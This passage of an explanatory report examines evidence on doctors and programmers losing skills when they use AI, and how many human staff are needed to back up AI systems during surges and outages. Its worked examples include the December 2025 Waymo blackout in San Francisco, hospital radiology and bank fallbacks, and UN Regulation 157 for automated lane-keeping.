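The examinations with AI give some support to the idea that the patients had changed. In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, less than the 28.4 percent they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same AI raised detection by about a fifth. If it did so in Poland, doctors whose skill had not changed would have found adenomas in about 21 percent of the later patients without it, close to the actual 22.4 percent. This rough calculation can't settle the matter, because the difference between 28.4 and 25.3 percent could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that the AI looked good in earlier trials partly because the doctors in the comparison groups had become worse without it.

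The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be chance. Detection fell most at the centres that started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

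Even if the AI caused the fall, disuse probably doesn't explain it. These doctors were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI, and almost as many as before. Skills built over decades would hardly fade in three months of such regular practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during a colonoscopy with AI. Such a change of habit could harm patients just as much as a loss of skill, but a doctor could probably reverse it faster.

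In a letter to the journal also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call deskilling "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps might concentrate on exposing more of the bowel wall or on judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues think this is harmless as long as the hospital preserves the abilities it needs when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said their study was designed to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

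### What happened in Norway and Japan

The main follow-up so far, which Mori also worked on, is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure doesn't require a laboratory result but depends on the doctor's estimate of size, so the Norwegian rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

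| Doctors | Examinations | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 2,177 | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days between AI days |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 3,208 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after removal |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 1,805 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after removal |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but this effect disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctors did the examinations. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

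For the experienced doctors, the result is fairly reassuring. The largest fall within the confidence interval, from 28 to about 23 percent, is slightly smaller in relative terms than the Polish study's main estimate. But these doctors detected no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it, in which case losing it would have had little effect on them. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that they tested doctors after the AI had been permanently removed, whereas the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without it. They suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone.

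A larger study from Japan had a similar result. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 patients at one hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who were good at it from the start. However, three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a small loss of skill. The journal's editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the findings but notes that the study team included developers of the AI.

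*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer in the rooms without AI. It attributes this to the AI drawing attention to trivial growths. If so, the harm occurs while the AI is running and is a separate problem from skill loss.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. Since then, the Norwegian and Japanese results have weakened the case that a few months of using AI makes experienced doctors worse at detecting polyps. None of these doctors went years without practice, so the studies provide little evidence about what would happen to doctors who did.

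### Programmers who learn with AI

The evidence is stronger that people learn less when AI does the work for them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with programmers learning Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. According to InfoQ (2026), the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python every week for at least a year, and none knew Trio. They completed two coding tasks, then took a quiz on what they had just used.

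Half of the participants had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, and the other half had only web search and the documentation. Engineer's Codex reports that the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01). The AI group took a median of about 19.5 minutes, versus 23 for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults).

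The programmers without AI had more practice fixing errors. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports that they ran into three times as many errors while coding, including errors specific to Trio that the quiz asked about. An assistant that prevents errors is useful to someone who wants a working program, but it also removes chances for a beginner to learn how to fix a broken one.

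How people used the assistant seems to have made a large difference to their scores. Programmers who asked it to explain concepts scored 65 percent or more, while those who only had it write the code scored below 40 percent. A third group, who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, scored highest, at 86 percent. This group still learned, but AI saved them little or no time, since they took 24 minutes on average, about as long as people working without it.

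Random assignment makes the comparison between programmers with and without the assistant sound. The comparison between ways of using the assistant is weaker, because the programmers chose their own approach, only a few took each one, and those curious enough to question the code might have scored well anyway. The trial also tested people on a single library, Trio, minutes after they had finished, so those who learned little about it that day could still have learned it later.

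### Later studies and null results

Other experiments on learning mostly point in the same direction. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes them as showing that AI can improve immediate performance while leaving later unassisted ability "flat or reduced", depending heavily on how people interact with it. It adds that this does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale, because no one has yet measured what the many millions of people who use AI can do without it.

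Trifonov and Levit describe two trials that show how much an AI tool's design matters. In a field experiment with school mathematics, students with unrestricted access to AI did better while they had it and worse on their own afterwards, but a version with guardrails that teachers helped design largely prevented the loss. In undergraduate physics, a carefully designed AI tutor substantially improved learning. They also cite four experiments with 3,562 people in which AI improved professional work, but the gains did not consistently carry over when people next worked alone. This is closer to a null result than to harm, since those people had not become worse.

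In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking AI for help, then alone again. When help was cheaper, people asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse in the final round. People chose whether to ask, so those who did may have done worse partly because they were already struggling.

A much larger observational study suggests that the effect depends on the person. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. It looked in their practice records for a pattern that suggests AI was replacing practice. Where the pattern was stronger, ordinary users improved more slowly, but users on the rosters of two elite contests did not. These contests forbid AI, so they may select people who had used it without giving up practice.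 The result therefore does not show that talented people can delegate freely.

In medicine, the doctors with the most to learn may rely on AI the most. In *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used AI for colonoscopy. Those early in their careers often responded to every alert and felt less afraid of missing something. Most of those late in their careers found the alerts distracting and stopped using the system. Thirteen interviews can't show that the early-career doctors learned less as a result. In Norway, the less experienced doctors ended up no better or worse than they started, although Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last.

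People may not know that they have failed to learn a skill. Trifonov and Levit cite two studies of logical reasoning, with 698 participants, in which AI made people more accurate but they substantially overestimated how well they had done. A beginner who has only ever worked with AI has seen mostly good results and had few chances to find out which ones came from their own ability. Their employer sees the same results, and neither of them could have noticed a decline in a skill the beginner never learned.

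### When the experienced people leave

An organisation can lose a skill even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose a plant with four people on each shift automates a process that its staff used to run by hand. A tenth of the staff leave each year, regardless of experience, and their replacements know only the automated plant.

| Years after automation | Staff who once ran the process by hand | Shifts with at least one of them |
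|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 82% |
| 20 | 12% | 40% |
| 30 | 4% | 16% |

In this invented example, former manual operators make up only a third of the plant's staff after ten years, but four shifts in five still include one. Most rescues would still work, and a manager would see little reason to worry. Over the next ten years, the share of shifts with a former manual operator halves. The real decline would probably be steeper, because the veterans' skills fade without use and because people hired at about the same time tend to retire at about the same time.

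Casner and colleagues found pilots' hand-flying skills in good condition, but only in those who had once mastered them. They warn that their results may no longer hold if airlines emphasize those skills less in initial training. Good results from today's pilots are therefore weak evidence of how well the next generation will fly by hand.

AI may also interrupt how experts pass on what they know. Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that senior engineers can often work faster and better with AI, but that the same systems can hold back younger colleagues who would have learned by working with them. Giving a routine job to AI instead of a junior engineer may be sensible each time, but juniors who never do routine jobs may not be ready for hard ones. This is still a forecast, because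 nobody has yet followed a profession for long enough to see whether it fails to produce a next generation of experts.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from accounting, where Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied a firm whose staff struggled after it withdrew a system that had automated part of their work. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a paper about what remains after organisations abandon AI systems, cites their research for three problems that can follow a withdrawal: too few skilled staff, the loss of tacit knowledge, and less confidence in human judgement. Tacit knowledge is what experienced people know but haven't written down, such as which client's figures always need a second look, so a firm can't recover it from a manual.

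Frimpong argues that managers often assume people's abilities will return once the system has gone. The accounting case shows that this assumption can be wrong, but a single case can't show how often, and there is little other evidence. Frimpong cites a hiring tool that Amazon withdrew, but no one has published how three years of using it affected the recruiters' judgement. Companies have reasons to announce a new system but few to report how their staff coped after its removal.

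### When a lost skill matters

People can lose many skills without harm. Few can still work out a square root by hand, for example, but a calculator that fails is easy to replace. Losing a skill matters only if someone may still have to use it, which depends on how often the AI will be unavailable or wrong and whether anything other than a person can take its place.

Colonoscopy allows a rough comparison of gains and losses. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 examinations at US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose by about 4 percentage points at hospitals that received the AI and fell slightly at the others. Suppose that doctors gain 4 points when the AI is on and, as the Polish figures suggest at their worst, lose 6 points when it is off. If it is off for a share *q* of examinations, the average change is

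4 × (1 − *q*) − 6 × *q*.

This is zero when *q* is 0.4, so even if the whole Polish effect was real, the AI would have to be off for more than 40 percent of examinations before the average patient was worse off. But patients examined while the system is down would still be worse off, including all those examined during a month-long outage at a hospital.

The calculation is different when failures are rare but severe. The 747 pilots almost never need to navigate by radio beacon, and an airline could reasonably let that skill decline if the aircraft carries enough independent computers. Pilots need to recognise a false airspeed reading just as rarely, but in an emergency no one else can do it for them, and Casner and colleagues found that half of their pilots struggled with it.

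People may also need a skill for a task they never perform. An editor who never writes articles still has to know what a good one looks like. Similarly, a programmer whose company uses agents to write all its code may never need to write any, but when the program starts losing customers' orders, the programmer has to find out why, or at least judge whether the agent's explanation makes sense. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the AI group fell furthest behind in debugging. An employer who asks only whether staff will ever do the work by hand again may therefore let them lose the skill they need to supervise it.

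## Staff and other resources when many systems need help at once

Whether enough people are available to step in depends on how many systems need help at once, and an engineer can't determine this by studying a single system and its supervisor.

Driverless taxis are a useful example of the problem because regulators and politicians have pressed the companies for numbers. A car can request remote assistance when its software cannot determine what to do. A worker, whom the companies usually call an agent, answers the request and then takes the next one, often from a different car.

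### How a few agents can back up thousands of cars

In a hypothetical fleet, 3,000 cars each request help once an hour, and 70 agents each take an average of one minute per reply. The cars send 50 requests a minute, so on average 50 agents are busy and 20 are free.

If cars need help independently of one another, the number of agents needed at once has a standard deviation of only about 7, the square root of the average of 50, and rarely reaches 70. By the Erlang C formula, a standard tool for planning call centres, about one request in 200 would have to wait, and those delayed would wait three seconds on average.

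When agents are shared across a fleet, a large fleet needs fewer of them per car than a small one. A fleet of 60 such cars keeps only one agent busy on average, but it needs five on duty to make waiting about as rare as in the large fleet. That is one agent for every 12 cars, compared with one for every 43 in the large fleet.

In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) used public data on driving and on how often self-driving test cars in California had needed a human to calculate how many people a remote support centre would need. They found that such a centre needs far fewer people than putting a driver in every car would, but that requests arriving in batches put much more strain on the staff. In the kind of assistance they modelled, one car can create many tasks at once, because software simulates many possible futures for a car that is approaching something uncertain,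 and a different person may choose the response to each.

If the fleet of 3,000 sent its 50 requests a minute in groups of 20 instead of one by one, the average workload would stay the same, but its standard deviation would rise from about 7 agents to about 23. The work would then need more than 70 agents roughly a fifth of the time, compared with about 0.3 percent of the time when the requests are independent.

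### When one cause makes many cars ask

Batches can also form when a single event, such as a power cut, a storm or a faulty software update, affects many cars. Engineers call this a common cause.

Suppose a common cause makes each of the 3,000 cars need help twice an hour. The fleet sends 100 requests a minute, enough to occupy 100 agents. The 70 on duty answer 70, so the backlog grows by 30 requests every minute. Bringing in 30 more agents would stop the backlog from growing but would not clear it. If requests return to normal after ten minutes, 300 are still waiting. The 70 agents can answer only 20 more requests than arrive each minute, so they need another 15 minutes to catch up.

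This simple count overstates the backlog in a long surge, because a car that has stopped to wait for a reply doesn't run into new trouble. If waiting cars send no further requests, the backlog grows more slowly and eventually levels off.

| Minutes after requests double | Waiting, by the simple count | Waiting, if stopped cars send no new requests | Delay for a new request in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
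| 5 | 150 | about 130 | about 2 minutes |
| 10 | 300 | about 240 | about 3 minutes |
| 30 | 900 | about 520 | about 7 minutes |
| 60 | 1,800 | about 720 | about 10 minutes |

The backlog levels off when about 900 cars are standing still. The other 2,100 then send 70 requests a minute, which is as many as the agents can answer. To prevent the backlog by taking cars off the road, a manager would also have to withdraw about 900. The company loses the use of 30 percent of its fleet either way, but acting early puts those cars in depots and parking spaces instead of leaving them in traffic lanes.

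Keeping enough agents for the worst day is expensive. To have 30 extra agents on duty around the clock, a company would pay for 262,800 hours of work a year. A six-hour surge would use 180 of them. Having people on call, withdrawing cars early or reducing how often each car requests help is usually cheaper. But on-call staff take time to arrive. If 50 extra agents started half an hour after the requests doubled, between 500 and 900 requests would already be waiting.

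An event that affects many cars at once, such as a blackout, can overload the human agents even if the number of requests stays the same. In a letter to a US senator, published with one from the driverless truck company Aurora (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo wrote that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Suppose four requests in five normally need no answer. If every request needed one during a blackout, the agents would have five times as many to answer.

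### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, about 130,000 homes and businesses according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes, though, a car sends a human agent a request to confirm that it can safely go, and it waits for an answer.

Waymo (2026) gave its fullest account six weeks later, in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger service in driverless cars.

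| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | Some traffic lights are out, and Waymo's cars cross these intersections without notable trouble |
| about 3 pm | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| about 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level, and replies slow down |
| about 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
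| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted under the CPUC's definition, which covers cars that cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. Some cars must have stopped more than once, since there were more stops than cars, although some news reports gave the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says that not all the stops were at dark signals, and that some cars were stuck in traffic or behind another stationary vehicle.

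Waymo at first declined to say how many of its cars had stalled. Its representative cited trade secrets at a CPUC conference in early January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*.

Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, emphasised that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than four crossings for each stop. This is good evidence that they could usually handle a dark intersection. But it doesn't show how long they waited before crossing, and a car that waits ten minutes blocks the road for that time even if it then crosses safely.

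A few requests per car would have been enough to overwhelm the agents. In the invented fleet, 829 cars could double total demand by requesting help once every 13 minutes instead of once an hour. A taxi could easily pass several dark signals in 13 minutes. Waymo hasn't published its real request rate, so nobody outside the company can make the same calculation for December 20.

The separate hotline that police, firefighters and dispatchers use to reach Waymo was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent long periods on hold, once for 53 minutes. Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks had to retrieve about 60 cars, and emergency workers moved two more themselves. The power cut increased the need for help and also reduced Waymo's means of providing it, because it had reached some of the facilities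 to which the company was recalling its cars.

Waymo told the CPUC that it could not speculate about what the city's emergency services had experienced. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later reported that at least three Waymo cars had directly hindered them. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

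In one way, the blackout fits Cummings's idea of a latent functionality gap better than the Tempe crash does. Waymo relied on its cars to cross dark intersections, and when they requested confirmation for many of those crossings, there were too few people to respond. This could happen even if everyone was attentive and well trained. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early on, when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. The gap probably opened gradually as the fleet grew and the rule stayed the same.

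Waymo also had time to act. The first lights failed five hours before the surge, and Waymo's own facilities lost power two hours before it. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble, which by Waymo's account was almost an hour before it did. Suspending service at every power cut would strand passengers needlessly, but by 3 pm Waymo had more evidence of a problem than a few dark signals.

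In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that poor management of the queue of help requests may have added to the delay. Some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so helping the cars at the back of a jam would achieve nothing until agents had helped the one at the front. The danger, though not its timing, was foreseeable, because Smith had already called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, and a federal advisory committee had recommended contingency planning in late 2024.

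### What Waymo changed and what the city wanted

Waymo told the CPUC that it had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context, so they ask for confirmation less often. In the hypothetical fleet, halving the doubled request rate would help more than adding 30 agents, because it would also let the original 70 clear the backlog.

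City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on March 2, 2026. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company apologised and took responsibility for the communication failures. Its representatives said it had improved staffing for large incidents, but would not say how many people it had added. The fire and emergency departments had both recommended connecting the cars' software to the city's warnings to avoid an area, but the representatives would not commit to doing so.

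One supervisor objected that the city was relying on agents in the Philippines to assess conditions in San Francisco. Waymo's director of product management replied that their location had made no difference in the blackout. He was probably right, since the extra transmission time is a fraction of a second and the cars waited for minutes. He also said that Waymo analyses demand in detail and can add agents to match it, but on December 20 it had not added enough. Supervisor Myrna Melgar told KQED that the company's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but inadequate for disasters.

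Preparing for one cause of failure may not help with another. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge over the holiday and blocked traffic in San Francisco. More agents would have been little help, because an agent's advice can't move a car with an empty battery. The company would have needed more tow trucks, or cars that went to charge earlier.

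The other incident was a storm on November 18, 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused the service around 11 am. This response was closer to what Koopman had recommended. Even so, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars got stuck at flooded streets and caused traffic jams. A smaller fleet limits how many cars can need help at once, but the cars still on the road can block traffic.

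### The Senate inquiry and staffing ratios

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they used remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 cars per agent, the average used in the queue example. Waymo's letter adds that replies take seconds on average, so each agent can handle more requests than in the example.

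Not every agent can answer every request. Waymo matches each request with someone certified for that kind of task, and the 70 agents include a specialised US team that handles collisions, police and towing. If most requests in a surge are of one kind, far fewer than 70 people may be able to help.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo argued in its letter that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how well its system performs. That is reasonable as a point about the cars' driving, since many requests are precautionary and need no answer, but an outsider needs to know how many requests the agents get and how long each takes to judge whether 70 agents are enough. Waymo says it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing,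 so it has the figures.

The senator's report focuses more on where agents work and how quickly signals reach them. About half of Waymo's agents were in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The companies' average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Such delays could matter when an agent advises a car in moving traffic, but they add almost nothing to a queue that lasts minutes.

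The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information. Agents can therefore make a car's behaviour worse, and a company that clears a backlog during a surge by rushing them or bringing in less-trained people may get more such errors.

The fleet has grown since. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put it at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. With the same 70 agents, that would be 57 to 64 cars per agent, though Waymo has said that staffing will change with demand. If the cars need help half as often per mile, the same agents can support twice as much driving on an ordinary day, so a higher ratio isn't necessarily more dangerous. The danger is that the ordinary request rate falls while the number of cars that a blackout could stop keeps rising.

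Regulators could set a minimum ratio of remote operators to vehicles. According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026), China long required roughly one operator for every three vehicles but has since loosened the rule. At that ratio, 3,000 cars would require 1,000 operators, enough for almost any surge but far more than needed on an ordinary day. The article cites Waymo's 70 agents as evidence that the cars handle most driving alone, which is fair, but the figure doesn't show that 70 are enough when many cars need help at once.

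### When an organisation loses its AI service

During an outage, people can have to take over all of an AI system's work at once. For example, the hospital with two radiologists for the work of six might take 240 scans a day, when each radiologist can read only 40. The AI clears 160 scans as normal, and the radiologists read the other 80. If the AI stops, 160 scans go unread every day, and after three days the backlog is 480.

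When the AI returns, it can sort these 480 scans within minutes. But if a third of them need a radiologist, as usual, the two radiologists will have 160 more scans to read on top of a full day's work. Each would need two extra days to catch up, so patients would still be waiting after the outage ended.

Besides reducing the number of radiologists, the hospital may have rebuilt its care pathway, the series of steps that takes a patient from referral to treatment, around the AI. It might book more scans per hour because the AI reads them quickly, promise same-day results, close the overnight reading rota and stop keeping a manual list of urgent cases. Each change makes sense while the AI works, but if the AI fails, the hospital would have to reverse all of them within hours to go back to manual reading.

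A reduced service may be enough for a few days. If only 60 of the 240 daily scans are urgent, the two radiologists can read all of those and postpone most of the rest. But staff must first identify the urgent scans, and if the AI also did that sorting, they will have to work through the referral forms instead.

The hospital could also send scans to a neighbouring hospital, just as agents in other cities can help when a few robotaxis in San Francisco need advice. This works only if the same problem hasn't affected the neighbour. If two hospitals use the same AI supplier and each plans to rely on the other, both could be short of radiologists on the same day.

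*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) makes a similar point about banks. Many firms depend on a few suppliers of AI models, so a single fault can affect all of them at once, and no firm can see from its own records how many others share the risk. Shelby sorts AI systems by what a firm could do if it lost them. It could replace some with another model or supplier, and do without others for a while by using a manual process or simple fixed rules. The rest have no workable alternative, so losing the AI means losing the service.

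A firm may put a system in the wrong group because its plans mention a manual fallback that the firm has since dismantled or let decay. Shelby argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Naming a person as the backup counts only if the firm has staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise it often enough.

One of Shelby's examples is a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first questions, with a staffed contact centre behind it. The centre works as a fallback as long as it could handle all the questions. But the better the assistant works, the fewer questions reach the centre, and the stronger the case for cutting its staff. In another example, a bank replaces fixed rules for monitoring payments with a learned model and then switches the rules off. Keeping an up-to-date copy of the rules would preserve a fallback that needs few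 people.

These examples are illustrations, and Shelby offers no data on how many fallbacks are fictional. The argument seems sound, though, and in one real case, an accounting firm struggled after withdrawing its automated system because staff could not simply resume the work. That firm had chosen to withdraw its system, whereas an organisation can't choose when an outage begins.

A full manual fallback isn't always worth its cost, because a firm that kept enough people to do all the AI's work would save little by using the AI. If a tool that drafts internal memos fails, the sensible fallback may be to wait until it works again. A firm needs paid staff or a tested substitute for tasks where an interruption would cause serious harm within hours, and these are often a small part of what the AI does.

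### Rules on keeping services running

Financial firms already have legal duties of this kind. Shelby explains that British regulators require firms to identify their important services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption the service can undergo before the harm becomes intolerable. Firms must then show that they can stay within these tolerances under severe but plausible conditions. The transitional period for these rules ended in 2025. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to test their systems, report incidents and manage risks from suppliers. Both sets of rules cover AI that supports a financial service.

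A tolerance measured only in hours of downtime can miss degraded AI. Shelby describes a model for credit decisions that becomes less accurate as a bank attracts a new type of customer. The model still scores every application on time, so the bank's monitoring shows no fault. Shelby proposes that firms also decide in advance how inaccurate a system may become before they treat it as failed and use the fallback. Firms would then have to check the AI's answers regularly, which is harder when an outside supplier runs the model and can change it without notice.

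In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the AI Act's main obligations for high-risk systems, including human oversight, to December 2027 and August 2028. European banks were therefore legally required to keep their services running well before they were required to have people oversee high-risk AI.

Rules for robotaxis are looser. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. From July 1, 2026, California law requires companies to staff a phone line that lets emergency workers reach a person within 30 seconds. That addresses the 53-minute wait, but a dispatcher who gets through quickly still needs someone at the company who can move the car.

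CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records a protest by San Diego's public transit agency against Waymo's application to expand. The agency feared that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the San Francisco blackout. In May, CPUC staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during disruptions, and the company described its response teams and procedures. The staff approved the expansion on August 14. They ruled the agency's objections outside the scope of the review, partly because another state body, the Department of Motor Vehicles, judges whether the cars can operate safely on the road. The transit agency therefore could not use that review to press for more agents or retrieval crews.

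## Designing systems that need fewer sudden rescues

Finding extra radiologists or remote agents on the day of an outage is slow and expensive. Designers can act much earlier by building systems that need fewer rescues and that give people a better chance of succeeding when a rescue is needed.

### Finding the gap on paper

Cummings wants this work to begin at the requirements stage. The fourteen considerations in her article are mostly things to find out before engineers divide tasks between the AI and people. They fall roughly into four groups.

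| Purpose | What engineers should find out |
|---|---|
| Find where the AI is brittle | When, where and how it fails; which real-world conditions cause this; how the setting matters; whether the requirements should state an acceptable level of uncertainty |
| Find the human tasks this creates | Which new tasks people acquire; whether people and AI should have separate roles or share the work; how people can compensate for brittleness; which critical decisions need a backup; whether people can help detect attacks without becoming overloaded |
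| Allow for time pressure | How it affects people's decisions with different kinds of AI; whether users need explanations, and can use them in the time they have |
| Map the limits of both | Where the competence of the AI and of its users ends; when to show users the AI's reasoning and limitations; how failures affect trust and how to repair it |

Cummings also asks designers to map the dependencies that an AI system creates, so that they know which later processes will suffer if it degrades or fails. The AI's failure may be harmless in itself but cause serious failure in another process that has come to rely on it.

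Larwood and colleagues show how such a map could work, using an invented landing-order AI. They based the example on a December 2023 incident in which an air traffic controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. They draw each exchange between the controller and the AI, list the ways it could fail, and trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

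Suppose the airport lands 40 aircraft an hour with the AI, but a controller working by hand can manage only 28.

| Process that relies on the AI | What happens if the AI stops | What people would need |
|---|---|---|
| Landing clearances | The controller works out the order by hand | Capacity for 40 landings an hour, not 28 |
| Departures from other airports | Aircraft keep arriving at 40 an hour | A way to slow the flow, which takes 90 minutes to have an effect |
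| Gates and ground crews | Staff lose the predicted arrival times | A manual list that someone keeps up to date |

The first two rows show a gap. Every hour, 12 more aircraft arrive than can land. An aircraft that arrives 70 minutes after the failure waits 30 minutes, and one that arrives after 90 minutes waits 39. If aircraft typically carry enough spare fuel to wait 30 minutes, some will have to divert before the flow slows, however alert and skilled the controller is. The airport could close the gap by scheduling 37 landings an hour instead of 40, which would cut the longest wait to 29 minutes, or by having a second controller ready.

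An engineer can do this calculation before anyone installs the AI. With a similar calculation for dark traffic lights, Waymo might have learned before the San Francisco blackout how many requests its agents could face. But a map covers only the failures someone thought of, and the numbers in it may be guesses. Neither Cummings nor Larwood and colleagues tested whether teams that draw such maps have fewer accidents.

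### Stopping without help

Where the map shows that nobody could act in time, the system has to make itself safe. For an automated car that cannot continue, this usually means bringing itself to a stable, stopped state, called a minimal risk condition. In the invented group of drivers with a 10-second time budget, about 4 percent did not take over in time, including those who stayed asleep. A car that can stop itself would leave those drivers stationary, which is dangerous on a motorway but usually better than being in a moving car that nobody is driving.

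*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems that drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a request with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and switches off any entertainment on the car's displays. It keeps driving in the meantime. Within four seconds, it must make the request more insistent and add a warning that the driver can feel.

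If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins to stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request started. It turns on its hazard lights and normally brakes no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take over while it slows down. After a severe fault in the car or the system, the car may begin to stop immediately.

The lead time depends on the reason for the request. When the system knows in advance that it will have to hand over, for example at a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at the normal braking limit. The system must therefore ask at least about 520 metres before the exit, unless the car has already slowed down.

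For unexpected events, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the system doesn't have to ask the driver to take over until it detects them. The car must then wait at least ten seconds for the driver to respond, but it may reach a hazard sooner than that. For sudden hazards, the regulation requires the car to brake by itself, as hard as it can if necessary. Uber's engineers had delayed this automatic response by a second in the Tempe car.

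The car must also monitor the driver. It signals the driver to take over if they leave the seat for more than a second or unbuckle their belt. It must also detect at least two signs within 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h, and the car reacts as late as these rules allow but begins to stop as soon as they permit.

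| Seconds since the driver's last signs of being available | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 30 | Starts a warning |
| 45 | Issues a takeover request |
| 49 | Makes the request more insistent |
| 55 | Begins to stop |
| 64 | Has come to a standstill |

The car travels more than two kilometres in that time, and the system has to drive competently throughout. This sequence therefore protects against an absent driver but not against an AI that can no longer drive.

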